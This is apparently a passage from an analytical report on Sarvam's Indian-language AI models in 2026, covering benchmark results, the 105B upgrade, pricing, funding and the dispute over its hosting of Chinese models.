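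Dawar and colleagues also ran the 105B and three more models on a sample of 500 tasks, and the gap between English and the Indian languages persisted in all four. For the study's four main models, a Telugu question takes six times as many tokens as the same question in English, and languages that need more tokens tend to show larger gaps. Sarvam's tokenizer uses less than twice as many tokens for a Telugu word as for an English one, yet the 105B still does worse in Indian languages, so efficient tokenization alone does not close the gap.

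With hints about the relevant tables and values, models did about as well in Spanish, French and Italian as in English, and at most about two points worse on average in Arabic, Chinese and Korean. The Indian languages stayed 4 to 10 points behind English. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to a shortage of Indian-language text in training and to the difficulty of matching Indian administrative terms to English column names.

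### Ten languages or 22

Sarvam gives different counts of the languages its models support. On the page for the 8-bit 105B, it claims state-of-the-art performance for the model's size across 22 Indian languages. Its API documentation lists English and the "10 most-spoken Indian languages", which can be in native script, romanized or mixed with English.

The shorter list better matches the training, which spent a substantial share of its budget on the ten most-spoken languages. The figure of 22 refers to the languages that the tokenizer can encode efficiently and that IndiVibe covers. The models may well produce usable text in Maithili or Konkani, but good results in Hindi and Bengali could offset poor ones there in Sarvam's average win rate.

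Sarvam does not name its ten languages. If they are the ten with the most first-language speakers in the 2011 census, they would include Urdu but not Punjabi, so a company that needs either would need to ask Sarvam whether it is included. A developer would have to test the other languages separately. IndicParam, a 2025 benchmark for low-resource Indian languages, could be used for this, but the Nvidia and AI4Bharat evaluation does not include it.

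### Specialised or broadly multilingual models

The strongest evidence against specialisation comes from Gemma 4 26B, a general model with a quarter of the 105B's parameters, about 4 billion of them active. In the October evaluation, Gemma is ahead of the 105B on 25 of the 32 measures for which both have scores. The 105B leads only on one mathematics contest, the Indic Translation Bench and IndiVibe.

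Gemma also needs less computation in most languages. Sarvam's tokenizer produces about a fifth fewer tokens than Gemma 3's, but Sarvam's model has more than twice as many active parameters as Gemma, which outweighs the difference in tokens. In Odia, Gemma 3 uses about two and a half times as many tokens as Sarvam, so Sarvam and Gemma 4 need about the same computation per word if Gemma 4 splits text in a similar way.

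A general model may need little Indian text to do well on exams. In one experiment, the Nvidia and AI4Bharat researchers continued training a small Nemotron model on 200 billion tokens. When a tenth of those tokens were in Indian languages, the model's average on four tests in those languages rose from 45.5 to 63.1. Tripling the Indian share added only 2.5 more points. They did no run without Indian text, so some of the first gain may come from the extra training. No English score fell by more than 2.6 points.

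Specialisation helps much more with romanized text. A model trained on Malayalam in its own script solved 30 percent of school mathematics problems in romanized Malayalam, while a model also trained on romanized text solved 73 percent. The two training mixtures differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that skill in one script transfers poorly to the other. Sarvam trained its models on romanized text, which may account for part of their lead on IndiVibe.

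It also helps with translation into smaller languages. The researchers compared specialised translation models with general ones on single sentences, scored with chrF++:

| Model | Average, 12 larger languages | Average, 6 smaller languages |
|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2, 1B | 53.8 | 38.7 |
| Sarvam-Translate, 4B | 52.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, best setting for each group | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| TranslateGemma, 4B | 37.1 | 17.5 |

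Sarvam-Translate beats Google's translation model of the same size by 16 points in the larger languages and 21 in the smaller ones, which include Bodo, Maithili and Santali. It also beats a Gemma model almost eight times its size. This advantage did not reliably extend to whole documents with code, tables and equations, and the researchers chose Gemma 4 31B to translate their corpus into the twelve larger languages.

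Sarvam-Translate is a version of Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind. Sarvam got some of its best results in small languages by adapting a broad foreign model, at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Adapting a model is probably the better route for a company that only wants good Indian-language output. There are other reasons to pre-train a model in India, such as control over the technology and experience in building it, but the language scores so far provide little support for doing so.

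## June to December 2026: funding, new products and an upgraded 105B

In June 2026, three months after the release, Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, as Faisal reports in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026). HCLTech, a large Indian information technology company, led the round. A Bloomberg interview in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) dates the valuation to April, so investors may have agreed on the price some weeks before the round closed. The $234 million was about eight times the full price of the government-provided computing used for the first two models.

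### The trillion-parameter plan

In July Sarvam announced that it would build a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and sell access at a fifth of what global rivals charge. It also announced new voice tools and an inference platform (a service that runs models for customers) hosted in India, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

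If a tenth of the parameters were active for each token, as in the 105B, and Sarvam again used 12 trillion tokens, the final training run would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The 4,096 H100s that Sarvam had in 2025 would need about two months at a third of their top speed. That is feasible, and activating a much smaller share of the parameters, as many large models do, would shorten the run. Serving the model would be harder, because even at 4 bits each its weights would fill about 500 GB and need at least seven H100s to hold them.

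The news agency ANI described a different launch on 30 July. Its *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes Epoch Builder Edition, a platform on which banks, government bodies and startups could build and adapt their own language models. A private preview was due in August and general availability in late 2026. The platform reportedly came with new models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens and covering more than ten Indian languages.

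The platform and the trillion-parameter plan may both be real, but the 7B and 70B models are doubtful. Others describe the training data of Sarvam-1, from 2024, as two trillion tokens in ten Indian languages, so the report may have mixed up old and new details. Training a dense 70B on that much text would also have taken about as much computation as training the 105B, yet the 105B was the only Sarvam model in the company's catalogue of hosted models in November. The trillion-parameter plan has better support, since the government confirmed in November that it was backing the plan.

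Also in July, Sarvam took the 30B off its online chat service. Sarvam had recommended the 30B for real-time use in an earlier version of its documentation. It now recommends a conversational variant of the 105B, which needs more than three times as much computation per token as the 30B. Sarvam's November upgrade covers only the 105B, so anyone who builds on the 30B is still using weights from March.

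### Prism

On 4 November Sarvam launched Prism, a model that makes decisions within business processes and responds in 44 milliseconds. Its weights are open, so companies can adapt it and run it on their own machines, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reports that Sarvam built Prism on the 105B.

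A voice agent on Samvaad may take up to 15 milliseconds per token. At that pace, Prism's 44-millisecond response time allows about three tokens, so it probably returns a short label rather than a written answer. It might, for example, decide whether a bank should pass a caller to a human or whether a message is a complaint. A general model can make the same choice, but it would be too slow if it reasoned first.

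### Token Factory and the dispute over Chinese models

Sarvam then turned more openly to selling services. On 10 November it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) describes this as a shift in priorities and says that turning Sarvam's research into a sustainable global business is a bigger test.

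Six days later the company launched Token Factory, which runs eight open-weight models on GPUs in India and charges by the token. Six of the models are Chinese, including two from DeepSeek, two of Z.ai's GLM models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other two are Google's Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam's 105B. All eight use the same request format, so developers can switch models by changing a name in their code.

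Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes three layers in the service. A control plane receives each request, sends it to suitable chips and adjusts capacity to demand. A cache stores the processed form of text that many requests share. An inference engine handles prefill and decode separately, much as in the setup NVIDIA and Sarvam had tested for phone calls.

The launch drew an immediate backlash online from critics who objected that a company the government had chosen to build an Indian model was now selling access to foreign ones. Co-founder Vivek Raghavan made matters worse the next day by telling the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence".

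Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other founder, replied on X and in interviews. He made three main points:

- Sarvam bought the chips behind Token Factory with private money and used the subsidised ones to train the original 105B.
- Selling tokens brings in revenue, which Sarvam needs because building models is expensive.
- Many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country and need quick responses, which global providers do not always offer.

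The charge of misused subsidies looks weak. According to Faisal, Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March, eight months before the launch. On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, told reporters that the government had found no misuse, as webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports. He based this partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so the finding did not come from an independent audit. He added that AI companies need revenue and that government departments themselves use open-weight models to keep data in India.

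Kumar also said in his reply that about 20 startups received GPU time at a 40 percent discount, and that the government paid the subsidy to the cloud providers rather than to Sarvam. The ₹98.68 crore subsidy reported earlier for 2025 is 40 percent of the ₹246.72 crore that the Press Information Bureau counts as support, so the larger figure is probably the full price of the computing, most of which Sarvam paid itself.

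Krishnan also said the ministry was still supporting Sarvam's work on the trillion-parameter model. If the subsidised access ended in March, this support must take another form or come from a new award.

Raghavan defended the service on data-protection grounds. He argued that Indians who use models on foreign servers pay for the tokens and then "double-pay" with their data. Hosting in India addresses this problem, since a downloaded Chinese model can run without contacting its developer. Local hosting does not change what the model learned in training, however, so any political slant or gap in its knowledge of India remains.

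The more serious objection is that Sarvam may put its effort into hosting other developers' models instead of improving its own. By the time of the launch, it was processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one of DeepSeek's models. Kumar put India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day. If that means three trillion, Sarvam's traffic on this one model accounts for about 15 percent. At ₹13.75 per million tokens, Sarvam's average price for its own 105B, that traffic would earn about ₹226 crore a year, nearly as much as the full price of the 2025 computing. Actual revenue could be much lower because customers pay far less for repeated text. Even so, hosting other developers' models could become a larger business than selling access to the 105B, particularly as customers can now compare the models side by side.

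Sarvam had already announced a platform in July, so the platform itself was not a sudden change of course. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should answer for what it was expected to build, but they consider government policy the more important problem, because India has backed selected companies without creating the wider industry they need. On this view, Sarvam sells Chinese models because an Indian developer has few other sources of income.

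### Sarvam-105B-1711

Sarvam released an upgraded 105B on 22 November, while the dispute continued. The new weights, Sarvam-105B-1711, are the same size as the old ones. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam called them a checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) and said they improve reasoning, instruction following, tool use and Indian-language support.

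This suggests that Sarvam trained the existing 105B further instead of repeating the pre-training. Sarvam AI's documentation gives 12 trillion pre-training tokens, the same number as in March, and most of the listed improvements are in skills that developers usually teach in post-training. According to Kanchwala, Sarvam is releasing training and inference recipes with the weights, which could fill some of the gaps in its account of the first version. The licence is still Apache 2.0.

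Sarvam switched its online service to the new weights without changing the model's name. Existing programs kept working, but the answers they received may have changed, so a company that had tested the old version on insurance questions, for example, would need to repeat its tests. The conversational variant now runs on the same weights as the main model but has a shorter context window of 32K tokens.

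The documentation still lists the March scores, although the service no longer runs the March weights. Further training for conversation can make a model worse at other tasks, so these scores are a poor guide to the new version.

#### A longer window and a smaller file

The context window grew from 128K to 160K tokens, according to 葉. This may not have required much work from Sarvam, because the original 105B's position settings probably already allowed 163,840 tokens (160K). Sarvam's online service still limits requests to 128K, so only those who run the model themselves can use the longer window.

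The model has become much easier to run. Sarvam published a 65 GB version in NVFP4, the 4-bit format for Blackwell chips, which fits on a single RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Sarvam's instructions for the 8-bit version of the first release used two H100s. NVFP4 stores a scale for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 60 GB if all the weights use the format. The other 5 GB probably come from parts that Sarvam kept at higher precision.

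The card has about 31 GB left for other uses, mainly the KV cache. A text that fills the 160K window takes about 6 GB, so the card could hold four or five such texts at once. A typical phone call of 3,700 tokens takes less than 0.14 GB, so well over a hundred would fit in memory, although the card might be too slow to handle them all at once. A hospital or a district office could therefore run the model on one machine without sending data to anyone.

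#### The price

Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens, ₹0.25 per million cached input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. These introductory prices apply until the end of 2026.

Faisal reports that Sarvam cut its blended price by two-thirds, to ₹13.75 (about $0.15) per million tokens. The earlier blended price was $0.44 (about ₹40), according to 葉. A blended price combines input and output prices in a fixed proportion, and a ratio of three input tokens to one output token gives exactly ₹13.75.

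That earlier price is hard to reconcile with Sarvam AI's *Pricing*, which seems to be an older price list. The highest rates on that list match those that LLMBase, a model directory, gives for the March version of the 105B.

| ₹ per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older list | 4 | 2.50 | 16 | 7.00 |
| November 2026 | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | 13.75 |

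By this comparison, the blended price almost doubled. Sarvam may have measured its cut against a regular price it had not been charging, or against a price list that applied between the two compared here. If ₹40 is the regular price, customers could pay almost three times as much from January.

The effect of the new prices on a customer depends mostly on caching. For a voice agent with prompts of 3,584 tokens and replies of 128, as in Sarvam and NVIDIA's tests, the cost of a thousand replies without caching rose from ₹16 on the older list to ₹39 in November. With 3,000 tokens of each prompt in the cache, it fell from ₹12 to ₹10. The new prices therefore favour customers who send the same long instructions with every request.

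### The before-and-after scores

Sarvam reports that in its internal testing, the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the first release to 73.9 for the new weights, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1.

The low starting score on the agent tests is believable. The 105B did well on Tau2 in March, but in April Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it below all its similar-sized rivals overall, and it failed almost all the Terminal-Bench Hard tasks. An average over eight tests could easily include several that the first version did badly on. If so, part of the 31-point gain would come from fixing basic failures, such as malformed tool requests, which further training can often correct quickly.

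The Indian-language figures are more puzzling. In March, Sarvam reported that the 105B won 90 percent of comparisons on IndiVibe. Eight months later, it gave the same model a score of 30.1, presumably out of 100. Sarvam does not name the test behind the new figures, but the earlier results narrow the possibilities.

One possibility is that Sarvam again used IndiVibe but had a judge score each answer separately, as Nvidia and AI4Bharat did in October. The 30B scored 63 for usefulness under that method, almost certainly with its March weights. If so, the first 105B would have scored only half as much as the 30B, which is unlikely for two models with similar training.

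Both figures could also be win rates against different opponents, 90 percent against weak models in March and 30 percent against a strong one in November. The new weights would then win 79 percent of comparisons with an opponent that usually beat the old ones. Alternatively, the 30 and 79 percent figures could come from a different, harder test, such as one that requires the model to follow instructions or use tools in an Indian language. Either explanation fits the evidence better than a collapse on the original test.

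Whichever is right, Sarvam had probably improved the model considerably by October, when the version that Nvidia and AI4Bharat tested came first for usefulness on IndiVibe.

### The comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite

Sarvam says the new model matches Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, at less than a fifth of the price. Kumar called it "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". In February he had made a more ambitious comparison, between the 105B and DeepSeek R1.

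On the eight agent tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0, 0.1 points above Sarvam's model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averages 66.3. Kanchwala took these figures from a post on X by a user named Pratham. Models with similar averages can still differ widely on single tests, so a company that mainly needs tool use, for example, would learn more from comparing the models on that.

Sarvam also claims a new Pareto frontier, meaning that no rival in its comparison is both cheaper and more accurate. It measured accuracy by averaging scores for instruction following, chat, tool calling and Indian languages. Including Indian languages is reasonable for Indian customers, but it favors Sarvam's model, which was trained heavily on them. A company that works in English would need an average that excludes them.

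The post's price comparison is mostly sound, but one number is mislabelled. The post converts ₹25 per million output tokens to $0.15 and compares this with $0.85 for Gemini. However, $0.15 is Sarvam's blended price, and at the exchange rate implied by that price, ₹25 is about $0.27. If Google's $0.85 is also a blended price, Gemini costs 5.7 times as much as Sarvam's model. If it is an output price, Gemini costs only about three times as much. The first reading is more likely because it matches Sarvam's claim that its price is less than a fifth of Gemini's.

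Gemma 4 31B, which Sarvam included in its comparison, may be the stronger competitor. It is also open-weight, and in October it scored higher than the 105B on most tests in Indian languages. Nvidia and AI4Bharat would have to rerun their tests to show whether the November weights still score lower.

### Who uses the models

Sarvam itself is the most visible user of the upgraded 105B. It put the new weights into Samvaad and into its office assistant, Indus Cowork, and is aiming both products at banks, government departments and other organizations with sensitive data. NVIDIA names the lender Tata Capital and the technology company Infosys as customers of Sarvam, but they may be using its speech or document models as much as the 105B.

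By December, the 105B's page on the government's AI Kosh repository had 13,472 views, about 18 for every download. On Hugging Face, developers have published several versions of the 30B. These include evil-dreams, described in *Sarvam-30B Runtime-Optimized Inference System*, and the compressed versions from the French and Indian energy contest. They mostly make the model smaller or faster. Versions trained for a new purpose, such as law or farming in Marathi, would be stronger evidence that the open weights are useful to others.

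The evidence of demand is clearer for Sarvam's document reader, Sarvam Vision. Customers had digitised more than 35 million pages with it when Sarvam cut the price from ₹1.5 to ₹0.5 a page, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing*. At the old price, those pages would have brought in a little over ₹5 crore (less than $600,000). That is little income for a company worth $1.5 billion, which helps explain why Sarvam went into hosting.

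Agreements are easier to find than results in Sarvam's government work. Sarvam has signed a memorandum of understanding with C-DAC, a state research organization that develops computers, to combine Indian computing hardware with Sarvam's models and applications (Sarvam AI's *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack*). If C-DAC can supply suitable machines, the partnership would reduce Sarvam's dependence on NVIDIA, which is the weakest part of its claim to sovereignty. But the memorandum is only a statement of intent, and training a trillion-parameter model on Indian chips would be far harder than running a finished one.

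At the November release, Kumar promised several more models for vision, speech and small devices within two weeks, by 6 December. It is unclear whether any had appeared by 5 December. A model for small devices would be the last of the three types that Sarvam promised when the government selected it in April 2025.
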